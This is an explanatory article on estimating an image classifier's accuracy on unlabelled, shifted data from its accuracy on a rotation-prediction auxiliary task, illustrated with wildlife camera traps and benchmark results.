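# Self-supervised auxiliary tasks as a label-free estimate of classifier accuracy on shifted data

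## The problem of measuring accuracy without labels

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as animal species or types of tissue. Its accuracy is the share of pictures it puts in the right class. Measuring accuracy requires labels, which are correct answers that people have written down, but classifiers are often used on pictures that nobody has labeled. One way to estimate accuracy on those pictures is to train the classifier on a self-supervised auxiliary task alongside its main one. This is a second task whose correct answers a computer can generate from the pictures themselves. The classifier's score on the second task can then be used to estimate its accuracy on the first.

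Wildlife cameras show why a way to estimate accuracy without labels would be useful. In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) trained and tested six classifiers on 47,279 pictures from 36 motion-triggered cameras in Alberta. Parks Canada staff had sorted the pictures into 55 classes of animals and human activities. The best classifier got 95.6% right when tested on a random tenth of the pictures held back from training, but the same design got 68.7% when trained on about four fifths of the locations and tested on the rest.

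Suppose a warden puts up a camera in a new valley and runs the trained classifier on its pictures. The 95.6% measures how well the classifier does on more pictures from the old cameras, and it may be too high even for those. The cameras take bursts of five pictures one second apart, so a random split by picture probably leaves near-copies of many test pictures in the training set. The 68.7% is closer to what the warden wants, but it is an average over five groups of held-back sites, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points between groups. Accuracy in a single valley could easily be further than that from the average.

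Much of the drop comes from the background. A fixed camera photographs the same trees thousands of times, and models learn to exploit them, as Fergus (2026) explains in *Standing on Open Shoulders*. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed early on, in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, that models transfer poorly to new locations. There is no standard discount to apply to the old accuracy figure. In *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, Alsini (2026) reviewed 201 studies of automated camera-trap analysis and found measured losses from six points to nearly seventy, and only 62% of the studies had tested beyond their training data. Accuracy can also fall when a camera stays in place, because the vegetation in front of it changes over time.

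The obvious way to measure accuracy on the new pictures is to label some of them, and this works well for one site. If the true accuracy is around 70%, a random sample of 400 labelled pictures gives an estimate with a standard error of about 2.3 points. But somebody who can tell a marten from a fisher has to label a new sample for every site and every season. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single mid-sized British deployment produces tens of thousands of pictures a month. In other fields the labels come late or never. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower defaults months after making the loan.

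Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, put the problem formally. Take a trained classifier $f$ and a test set of $M$ pictures $x_1, \dots, x_M$ with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_M$. The accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} [\,f(x_i) = y_i\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The task is to find a procedure that takes only $f$ and the unlabelled pictures and returns a number close to this one.

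Estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels is harder than detecting that the data have changed. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, ran a tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference hospitals. All four of their statistical measures showed that both hospitals' data were very different from the reference data. At one hospital, the classifier's score fell by about 0.25 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the other, it rose slightly, even though one of the measures put that hospital twice as far from the reference as the first. Detecting a shift was therefore little help in deciding whether to trust the diagnoses.

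### Three kinds of shift

A shifted test set comes from a distribution $Q$ that differs from the training distribution $P$. Both are joint distributions over an input $x$ and its label $y$. Researchers distinguish three ways in which $P$ and $Q$ can differ.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes ($P(x) \neq Q(x)$), but the right answer for any given input stays the same ($P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

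In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, so $P(y) \neq Q(y)$ while $P(x \mid y) = Q(x \mid y)$. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, gives the example of a lung X-ray classifier when a pandemic arrives. A much larger share of patients now has viral pneumonia, but infected lungs look the same as they did before.

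In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so that $P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x)$. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of soft drink names, which vary across the United States, so the correct label for the same bottle can depend on the state.

Real moves tend to combine these kinds of shift. The new valley has new scenery, which is covariate shift. It also has its own mix of species. In the Parks Canada data, some animals, such as Canada geese, appeared only at particular locations. There may also be some concept shift, because one of the 55 classes is "indiscernible", and two wardens could well disagree about which images belong in it.

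The distinction matters here because darkness is visible in unlabelled pictures, whereas a change in labelling may not be. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme case, in which every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, but the pictures stay exactly the same, so nobody could detect the change by looking at them. Milder ambiguities occur in practice. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because people are losing interest, or because a failed database join has filled the column with zeros. The two causes can look alike in the recorded data, but only the first makes more people leave.

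Any label-free estimate therefore requires an assumption about the shift. The usual assumption is covariate shift with an unchanged set of classes, and *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) states the problem this way.

### One network with two tasks

The classifiers in question are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The first layer takes the brightness values of the pixels, and the last produces one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, a computer feeds in labelled pictures and calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low score. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.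 The numbers passed between layers in the middle of the chain are called features. They respond to edges, textures or shapes, and later layers use them to tell the classes apart.

A self-supervised task is one whose correct answers come from the input itself, with no human labelling. Rotation is the simplest example. A computer turns a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle, which is already known. Researchers mostly use self-supervision to learn good features from large sets of unlabelled pictures, and wildlife classifiers now build on models trained this way. Fergus starts from two of them, DINOv2 and DINOv3. Using self-supervision to measure accuracy is a separate idea and requires a particular network layout.

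Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, describe that layout in its plainest form. Nearly all the layers form a shared encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features. Two separate final layers, the heads, take that list as their input. One head gives a score for each of the $K$ classes of the main task, the classification whose accuracy one wants to know. The other gives four scores, one for each rotation, and so answers the auxiliary task. In joint training the computer minimises the sum of the two losses,

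$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

Each head learns only from its own loss, but the shared encoder learns from both losses, so its features have to serve both tasks.

At a new site, the computer rotates each picture into all four orientations and runs them through the network. A thousand unlabelled pictures give four thousand copies with known rotations. The share of rotations the network predicts correctly is its auxiliary accuracy, and guessing would score 25%. The classification head also predicts a class for each of the thousand pictures, but nobody can check those predictions without labels.

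The central idea is that both heads depend on the same features, so a shift that spoils the features should hurt both tasks, and the visible damage to one can stand in for the hidden damage to the other. To convert one figure into the other, one takes a labelled test set from the original source and makes many altered copies of it, with blur, noise or new backgrounds. These synthetic test sets keep their labels, which means that both accuracies are measurable on each of them, and a straight line fitted through the pairs gives a rule for going from auxiliary accuracy to classification accuracy. Deng and colleagues were the first to try this with rotation. The method rests on an assumption about how shifts act: whatever is different at the new site must move the two accuracies along the same line as the artificial alterations did. Swapping the names of cats and dogs breaks the assumption outright.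 The pictures are the same, so auxiliary accuracy and the estimate are the same, while a classifier that was 95% right is now 5% right. (There is in fact a proof that no label-free estimate works for every shift.)

### Correlation and error

Studies of the method report two kinds of numbers that are easy to confuse. For test set $i$ of $n$, $a_i$ is the auxiliary accuracy, $c_i$ is the true classification accuracy, and $\hat{c}_i$ is the estimate of $c_i$ from the fitted line.

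Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the pairs $(a_i, c_i)$ follow some straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}},$$

where a bar marks the average over the test sets. It runs from −1 to 1, and is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line. Spearman's rank correlation is the same calculation with ranks in place of values, so it is 1 whenever a test set with higher auxiliary accuracy always has higher classification accuracy, even if the points follow a curve. R squared is the share of the variation in true accuracy that the estimates account for:

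$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}.$$

The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, equals the square of Pearson's $r$ for an ordinary least-squares line on the test sets used to fit it. On new test sets it can be much lower, and it is negative if the estimates do worse than always predicting the average accuracy.

The other two measures are in percentage points. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between $\hat{c}_i$ and $c_i$. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. Gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 10 points give a mean absolute error of 4 and a root mean squared error of about 5.3.

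Estimates can correlate highly with true accuracy and still have large errors. Suppose four new sites have true accuracies of 90, 80, 70 and 60%, and the fitted line gives 75, 65, 55 and 45%. Pearson's $r$ and Spearman's correlation between estimates and truth are both 1, yet every estimate is 15 points too low. These estimates would be good enough for deciding which site most needs attention, but not for deciding whether a site reaches 70% accuracy.

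Correlation also depends on how widely true accuracy varies across the test sets. On the sets used to fit a least-squares line, the root mean squared error is the standard deviation of the true accuracies multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$. With $r = 0.9$, the error is about 6.5 points if the standard deviation is 15 points, and about 2.2 points if it is 5. A collection of test sets that ranges from clean to barely recognisable will therefore tend to produce a high $r$ even when the individual estimates are rather imprecise.

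### The recurring datasets

The experiments draw on a small stock of public image collections. Three of them contain the digits 0 to 9:

- MNIST holds small black-and-white images of handwritten digits, and usually supplies the training data.
- USPS holds handwritten digits from American mail, and looks fairly similar to MNIST.
- SVHN holds house numbers cropped from street photographs, in colour and with clutter around them, and looks very different.

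The others contain photographs of objects and animals:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 tiny colour training images in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size and number in 100 classes.
- CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are corrupted versions of the two test sets, with 15 kinds of damage (types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion) at five levels of severity, which makes 75 shifted test sets each.
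- CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, whose makers imitated the original collection procedure, so that its shift is natural and mild.
- COCO consists of everyday scenes with outlines around the objects; Deng and colleagues use 12 of its classes for classification and also cut backgrounds from it to put behind MNIST digits.
- Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of the large ImageNet collection, with 200 classes and 500 training images in each.

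## Rotation prediction as the second task

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, introduced the rotation task for the usual purpose of self-supervision, learning features from unlabelled images. They argued that to recognise that a picture of a dog is upside down, a network has to locate the dog and learn which way up dogs normally appear, which it can do because people usually photograph things the right way up. Their network's features responded most strongly to eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as those of a network trained on object labels.

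Quarter turns are practical because they move pixels without changing their values. A computer can make them by flipping a picture and swapping its rows with its columns. Turning a picture by 45 degrees means calculating new pixel values, which can leave faint traces. A network could then learn to read the angle from those traces and ignore what the picture shows. On CIFAR-10, a classifier built on features from the four-way task got 89.06% right, compared with 88.51% for eight angles and 87.46% for only upright and upside-down pictures. A network trained on labels throughout got 92.80%.

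Every 20 passes through the data, Gidaris and colleagues also trained a new object classifier on the features learned so far. Rotation accuracy and object accuracy rose together, an early hint that the two abilities are linked. However, that experiment tested a changing network on the same pictures, whereas estimating accuracy at a new site requires testing one finished network on changing pictures.

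Rotation prediction is still in use. *V-GIFT* (2026) uses it to tune models that handle both images and text. It applies the same four rotations to COCO photographs, and the model has to reply with the angle as a number.

### Training and scoring

Deng and colleagues add a single fully connected layer as the rotation head, so each rotation score is a weighted sum of all the features from the shared encoder. The softmax function turns each head's scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

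Both losses are cross-entropies. The cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a head gives to the correct answer, so it is 0 when the head is certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Let $R_r(x)$ be picture $x$ turned by $r$ degrees, $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the classification head gives to the true class $y$, and $q(r \mid R_r(x))$ the probability that the rotation head gives to the true angle. For one picture,

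$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} = -\ln p(y \mid x),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{auxiliary}} = -\frac{1}{4} \sum_{r \in \{0, 90, 180, 270\}} \ln q(r \mid R_r(x)).$$

Training minimises the unweighted sum of the classification and rotation losses. The rotation loss uses all four copies of each image, but the classification loss uses only the upright one, and this proved important for accuracy.

Take a labelled picture of an elk from the warden's old cameras. Suppose that the classification head gives "elk" a probability of 0.80, and that the rotation head does well on the upright copy and badly on the last one:

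| Copy of the picture | Probability given to the true angle | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 90 degrees | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| 180 degrees | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| 270 degrees | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The four losses average 0.472. The classification loss is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.223$, so the total for this picture is 0.695. The copy turned by 270 degrees contributes most to this total. The computer then adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

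After training, the weights stay fixed. On a test set of $M$ pictures, the rotation head's answer $g$ for each copy is the angle with the highest probability, and the auxiliary accuracy is

$$a = \frac{1}{4M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \; \sum_{r \in \{0, 90, 180, 270\}} [\, g(R_r(x_i)) = r \,],$$

where the bracket is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Five invented pictures from the new valley might come out like this:

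| Picture | Rotations right, out of 4 | Class right? |
|---|---|---|
| Elk | 3 | yes |
| Wolf | 4 | no, "coyote" |
| Black bear | 4 | yes |
| Hare in falling snow | 2 | yes |
| Moose at dusk | 4 | yes |

The auxiliary accuracy is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The classification accuracy is 4 out of 5, or 80%, but the warden would need labels to fill in the last column. The model predicts all four of the wolf's rotations correctly but gets its class wrong, while it gets the hare's class right but two of its rotations wrong. The method can still work if the two tasks succeed on different pictures, as long as the two accuracies rise and fall together from one test set to the next.

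Auxiliary accuracy has a small sampling error of its own. With 1,000 pictures and a score of 85%, the standard error is about 0.6 points if the four rotation predictions for each picture are independent, and about 1.1 points if all four are always right or wrong together. The actual standard error is probably between these two values.

### What the extra head does to the classifier

Deng and colleagues set three requirements for the auxiliary task: it should not make the main classification task harder to learn, it should need very little change to the network, and it should not lower classification accuracy.

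Rotation clearly meets the requirement about the network. ResNet-50, one of the networks in the study, passes 2,048 features to its heads, so the rotation head adds about 8,000 weights to a network of more than 20 million. (Training does cost more, because four copies of each picture go through the encoder where one did before.) For the requirement about accuracy, Deng and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the rotation head:

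| Network | Accuracy without rotation head (%) | Accuracy with rotation head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-26 | 92.86 ± 0.10 | 92.84 ± 0.10 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 94.65 ± 0.15 | 94.75 ± 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 92.31 ± 0.13 | 92.51 ± 0.20 |

None of these differences is large compared with its margin. Using jigsaw puzzles as the auxiliary task lowered accuracy by about two points. The requirement about learning difficulty is vaguer, and the main evidence for it is also the unchanged accuracy.

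The result depends on classifying only upright pictures. In *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations*, Lee, Hwang and Shin (2019) tested a version of joint training in which the classification head was also trained to predict the class of every rotated copy. Accuracy fell from 92.39% to 90.79% on CIFAR-10, from 68.27% to 66.10% on CIFAR-100, and from 63.11% to 58.04% on Tiny-ImageNet. They attribute the drop to classes that depend on orientation. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and bats usually hang head down while birds do not, so a classifier trained to ignore orientation loses useful information.

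Lee and colleagues also trained networks to classify rotated copies without a rotation head, which separates the effect of the head from that of classifying rotated pictures. Those networks scored 90.44% on CIFAR-10 and 65.73% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the versions with the head, so on these datasets the loss of accuracy came from classifying rotated pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet the network without the head scored 60.21%, and adding the head lowered accuracy by about another two points. Deng and colleagues compared networks with and without the head only on CIFAR-10. I am less confident that the head is harmless for a classifier with 200 classes, or for one with the warden's 55.

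*MU-SHOT-Fi* (2026) describes a system that recognises human activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals and uses rotation prediction to adapt to new surroundings. The system partly blocks the rotation loss's influence on the shared features so that they stay useful for the main task.

The accuracies so far are for clean test pictures. On corrupted pictures, adding the rotation head does change the classifier's accuracy, mostly for the better. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues trained classifiers jointly with rotation prediction in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), two years before Deng and colleagues. They reasoned that stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra but don't show whether it is upside down, so the extra task should make a network use shape as well as texture. On CIFAR-10, adding rotation prediction raised accuracy from 94.7%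 to 95.5% on clean pictures and from 72.3% to 76.9% on average across corrupted ones. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points for Gaussian noise and fell slightly only for JPEG compression.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested joint training on its own as a baseline for their method in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. Joint training lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 8.9% to 8.1%, and on the newly collected CIFAR-10.1 from 17.4% to 16.7%.

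The benefit is less reliable in adversarial training, which trains the network on images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. Hendrycks and colleagues raised accuracy under attack from 44.8% to 50.4% by adding rotation prediction. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon, 2021) shows that the gain depends on how the rotation loss is used. Adding the loss on unattacked copies of the images left accuracy at the same attack strength almost unchanged (44.7% before, 44.5% after). Accuracy rose to 48.1% only when they also used the rotation loss to choose the misleading changes.

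A jointly trained classifier can match an ordinary one on the old cameras and still differ from it by several points in fog or snow, so the accuracy estimate applies only to the jointly trained network. A warden who already runs an ordinary classifier would have to replace it to use this estimate, because training a second network with a rotation head would not show how accurate the first one is.

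### The correlation study

To test whether rotation-prediction accuracy and classification accuracy are correlated, Deng and colleagues needed many labelled test sets with the same classes but different appearances. Few exist, so they made hundreds of synthetic ones for each dataset.

The MNIST experiment uses 1,000 sets made by changing the background behind the digits. The CIFAR-10 experiment uses the 75 sets of CIFAR-10-C and 425 new ones. Each new set combines three operations, applied at random strengths and drawn at random from sharpness, histogram equalisation, colour temperature, solarisation (inverting the bright pixels), automatic contrast, brightness and rotation. The COCO experiment uses the same mixture of 75 corrupted and 425 transformed sets. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet experiments use 500 new sets each.

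They then plotted classification accuracy against rotation accuracy, with one point per test set, and calculated Pearson's $r$ for each network:

| Dataset | Classes | Altered test sets | Network | Pearson's $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1,000 | LeNet-5 | above 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | DenseNet-40-12 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | ResNet-26 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 500 | ResNet-44 | 0.981 |
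| COCO | 12 | 500 | ResNet-50 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | DenseNet-40-12 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | ResNet-26 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | ResNet-44 | 0.910 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | VGG-19 | 0.921 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 500 | ResNet-50 | 0.919 |

(The paper also gives 0.981 for DenseNet-40-12 on CIFAR-10, in a table.)

All of these correlations are high, but differences that look small can have a large effect on prediction error. If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points in both cases, a least-squares line would have a root mean squared error of about 3 points on CIFAR-10 ($r = 0.977$) and 7 on COCO ($r = 0.883$), even on the altered sets used to fit it.

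The correlation may weaken as the number of classes grows, since the rotation task always has four answers. CIFAR-100 has a lower $r$ than CIFAR-10 for all three networks listed under both. Deng and colleagues guess that with about 10,000 classes the correlation might fall further but would stay high, though they did not test this. The number of classes cannot fully explain the differences in $r$, because COCO has only 12 classes and the lowest exact value in the table.

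Other researchers have found similar correlations by varying the network and keeping the data fixed. In *SelfAugment*, Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of encoders without labels, using different augmentations of the training images. They froze each encoder, trained a small rotation predictor on its features, and compared the predictor's accuracy with the features' performance on labelled tasks. The rank correlation was above 0.94 across six datasets. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.905 in a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, with a looser relation among the encoders that classified poorly.

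Both results support the idea that features useful for distinguishing rotations also tend to be useful for distinguishing objects. However, they concern choosing the best of several networks for one dataset, which Deng and colleagues treat as a separate problem from estimating the accuracy of one fixed classifier in changing environments. A high correlation across networks does not guarantee a high correlation across test sets, or vice versa.

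### What the points represent

All the points in any one plot come from the same network, tested on versions of the same photographs. The 500 CIFAR-10 sets contain five million images made from 10,000 photographs.

Because the photographs stay the same, a difference between two points can only come from the alteration, and its effect on both tasks is easy to see. But this also makes the plots tidier than plots of real sites would be. Some sites have animals standing in the open, where they are easy to recognize, and others have half-hidden ones. This variation would move points away from the line in ways that 500 copies of one test set cannot show.

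The points are also not independent. Five of the CIFAR-10-C sets use the same kind of fog at different strengths, and any two of the 425 transformed sets may share one or more operations. The CIFAR-10 and COCO experiments together draw on about 20 kinds of alteration. If the 500 COCO points were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval around $r = 0.883$ would run from roughly 0.86 to 0.90. If they carried only as much information as 20 independent points, it would run from roughly 0.72 to 0.95. The true amount of information is probably between these two cases. The 1,000 MNIST sets are even less varied, since they change only the background.

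A wider interval would still describe only alterations of this kind. Blur, noise and new colours change how a picture looks but leave its subject, its framing and the proportions of the classes as they were. A new valley changes all three. It may have more hares and fewer elk, animals that pass closer to the camera, and young ones that the old sites never recorded. The correlation study is therefore good evidence that the two accuracies fall together when picture quality drops, but much weaker evidence about what happens at a new site. Testing that requires test sets made of different photographs.

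Such sets are scarce. Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the available test collections in *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* and found that most either covered few environments or consisted of artificial corruptions. They assembled 180 new sets for the CIFAR-10 classes by querying image search engines and image-generating models in various ways. Pictures from a search engine have new subjects, framing and backgrounds, so a correlation across those sets would be a harder test of the method than one across altered copies of existing images.

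## From auxiliary accuracy to an accuracy estimate

If the warden's network gets 85% of the rotations right in the new valley, the warden can convert that figure into an estimate of classification accuracy using a line fitted to synthetic test sets. Deng and Zheng worked out how to make these sets in bulk for a different label-free estimate, and Deng and colleagues reused the idea for rotation.

### Making the synthetic test sets

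The process starts from a seed set, a collection of labelled images with the same source and classes as the training set but no images in common with it. A network does unusually well on images it has trained on, so altered copies of those could give a misleading line. In the rotation study, Deng and colleagues used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and the COCO validation set as seeds.

Deng and Zheng turn a seed set into a new test set in two steps. They first pick a random photograph from COCO, cut patches from it, and put one patch behind the object in each seed image. MNIST digits are easy to separate from their background because the images are black and white, and the COCO images come with object outlines. They then choose three of six operations (automatic contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and translation) and apply them to every image, at a random strength for each.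 They repeated this with different photographs and choices of operations to make 3,000 test sets of digits and 1,600 of photographs.

They also point out that if a test set contained entirely different classes, the fitted rule would still return an accuracy, but it would be wrong. The same is true of a test set made up only of ambiguous or deliberately misleading pictures. They suggest including such cases among the synthetic sets, or first running a separate detector that rejects unfamiliar images.

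### Fitting the line

For each synthetic set $i$, the computer records the auxiliary accuracy $a_i$ and the classification accuracy $c_i$. The estimate has the form

$$\hat{c} = w_1 a + w_0,$$

and fitting means choosing the slope $w_1$ and the intercept $w_0$ so that the gaps $e_i = c_i - \hat{c}_i$ are small overall. Ordinary least squares adds up the squares of the gaps. A few odd sets can then tilt the whole line, because a gap of 10 points counts a hundred times as much as a gap of 1 point. Deng and colleagues use the Huber loss, which treats small gaps like least squares but is gentler on large ones:

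$$h(e) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le \delta, \\ \delta\left(|e| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } |e| > \delta. \end{cases}$$

With $\delta$ at 2 points, for example, a gap of 10 points adds 18 to the total, where half its square would add 50.

Suppose the warden's line is $\hat{c} = 1.2a - 25$, with both accuracies in percent. An auxiliary accuracy of 85% then gives an estimate of $1.2 \times 85 - 25 = 77\%$. The slope also multiplies any error in the auxiliary accuracy. On 1,000 pictures, that accuracy has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.1 points, which becomes 0.7 to 1.3 points in the estimate.

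A line has only two parameters, so fitting one doesn't take many sets. In the rotation study, the error on real test sets leveled off once the line was fitted to about 200 synthetic sets. Deng and Zheng got good results with as few as 50, although their line used a different measurement as its input. Two hundred altered copies of a 10,000-image seed set come to two million images, or eight million after rotation. The network has to score all of them but needs no further training.

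### Estimates on real test sets

Deng and colleagues evaluated their lines on six real test sets. For a small network trained on MNIST, the test sets were SVHN, which contains street numbers, and USPS, which contains postal digits. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the test set was CIFAR-10.1. For a third network, trained on 12 classes from COCO, the test sets were pictures of the same classes from Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet, three other collections of object photographs. All six sets have labels, which Deng and colleagues used only to check the estimates.

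| Training data | Test set | True accuracy (%) | Estimate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SVHN | 23.06 | 24.84 | +1.78 |
| MNIST | USPS | 65.52 | 53.10 | −12.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 88.15 | 91.89 | +3.74 |
| COCO | Caltech | 92.61 | 90.70 | −1.91 |
| COCO | Pascal | 86.43 | 89.29 | +2.86 |
| COCO | ImageNet | 87.83 | 90.98 | +3.15 |

The mean absolute error over the six estimates is 4.3 points. Five of them are within four points of the true accuracy, which is useful for coarse decisions. For example, the estimate of 24.84% for SVHN is low enough to rule out using the classifier on house numbers. However, four of the six estimates are too high, and overestimates are more dangerous than underestimates when deciding whether to trust a classifier.

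The only large miss is on USPS. Deng and Zheng's line had a similar miss there, estimating 50.14% for a classifier whose true accuracy was 64.08%. Their line predicts accuracy from the Fréchet distance, which measures how far the average and spread of the classifier's features on a test set are from those on the training set. Both lines were fitted to synthetic sets of digits with photographs behind them, while USPS digits have plain backgrounds and differ from MNIST mainly in the handwriting and scanning. That may explain the misses, but Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network to estimate accuracy from fuller statistics of the features, and it gave 64.11% for USPS. So the synthetic sets may have contained enough information, and one number per test set may have been too little to capture it. With only one test set, the neural network's closer estimate could also be luck.

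On Caltech, the rotation line did much better than the distance line. Caltech photographs mostly show one prominent object against a simple background, which makes them easy to classify but very unlike the cluttered scenes of COCO. The distance line predicts lower accuracy for images that differ more from COCO, so it estimated 79.77% when the true accuracy was 93.40%. The rotation line's estimate was off by less than two points. Rotation accuracy has an advantage here because the network performs the rotation task on the new pictures, and easy pictures can make that task easier too.

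The COCO results look less impressive as a comparison between test sets. The true accuracies range over 6.2 points, but the estimates range over only 1.7. Caltech has the highest true accuracy, but the line put ImageNet slightly above it. The $R^2$ of the three estimates is about −0.04, so guessing the average true accuracy for every set would have been marginally better, though that average can't be known without labels. The line got the general level of accuracy right but did little to distinguish the three sets.

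Deng and colleagues also altered the three photograph collections with operations not used to fit the line. One version had squares cut out of the pictures and fewer shades of colour, and the other had speckled noise and smoothing. The estimate's error was 0.01 points on the first version of Caltech and 2.95 on the second, but 6.35 on the first version of Pascal. On four further natural test sets, the root mean squared error averaged 3.07 points. This is decent evidence that the line can be used on images with unfamiliar kinds of damage. Deng and colleagues also suggest that a small number of labelled test images could help adjust the estimates.

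With enough labelled data from different places, one could fit the line to real sets instead of synthetic ones. Sun and colleagues test estimation methods this way on the 180 sets of CIFAR-10-Warehouse. They fit a line on 179 sets, estimate the accuracy on the one left out, and repeat this for every set. The warden could do something similar by keeping a dozen of the old cameras out of training and treating each as a labelled test set. Twelve points would give a less reliable line than 200, but they would reflect how real sites vary, including in their mix of species.

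### Thresholds on confidence and entropy

A classifier's own probabilities offer a simpler estimate that needs no second task. Deng and colleagues compared their line with two versions of it. The first takes the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, and counts the picture as correctly classified if that probability is above a threshold. The estimated accuracy is the share of pictures that pass. The second uses the entropy of the $K$ class probabilities $p_k$,

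$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k,$$

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class has the same. It counts a picture as correct if the entropy is below a threshold. The table gives the root mean squared error in points for each group of test sets.

| Method | SVHN and USPS | CIFAR-10.1 | Caltech, Pascal and ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.8 | 16.74 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
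| Probability above 0.9 | 24.85 | 1.30 | 8.25 |
| Entropy below 0.2 | 22.97 | 1.05 | 5.82 |
| Entropy below 0.3 | 17.98 | 5.65 | 0.41 |
| Line on rotation accuracy | 8.87 | 3.74 | 2.68 |

The linear fit from rotation accuracy gives clearly better estimates than the four thresholds on digits, but three of the thresholds give better estimates on CIFAR-10.1, and an entropy threshold of 0.3 was almost perfect on the photographs.

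Choosing the threshold is difficult. The best entropy threshold for CIFAR-10.1, 0.2, gives an error of 5.82 points on the photographs, and the best one for the photographs, 0.3, gives an error of 5.65 points on CIFAR-10.1. Finding the best threshold for a new test set would require comparing the estimates with the true accuracy, which can't be computed without the missing labels. Even a threshold that worked at one site may fail at the next, because the test environment keeps changing. Deng and Zheng had the same difficulty with their own classifiers, where a probability threshold of 0.7 gave an error of 1.49 points on photographs and 18.11 on digits.

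The comparison is a little unfair to the thresholds, though. The rotation line was fitted to hundreds of labelled synthetic sets, while the thresholds were round numbers chosen by hand. One could use the same synthetic sets to choose a threshold, and Deng and colleagues say that a strategy for choosing one might make these methods more practical. Later rival methods do set their thresholds from labelled data. The table is therefore good evidence against choosing a threshold by hand, but weak evidence that rotation contains more information than the classifier's own probabilities.

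### How large an error to expect

If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical residual, or distance from the fitted line, is about 7 points on COCO and 3.2 on CIFAR-10. Reducing it to 2 points would require a correlation of 0.991.

These residuals can be compared with the error from labelling a random sample. If the true accuracy is around 70%, an estimate from about 200 labelled pictures has a standard error of 3.2 points, and an estimate from about 40 has a standard error of 7 points. A line like the COCO one would then be roughly as precise as labelling 40 pictures, which takes an afternoon. For one valley, the warden might as well label them. The line becomes attractive when there are hundreds of sites, or when the labels need a specialist or arrive months late.

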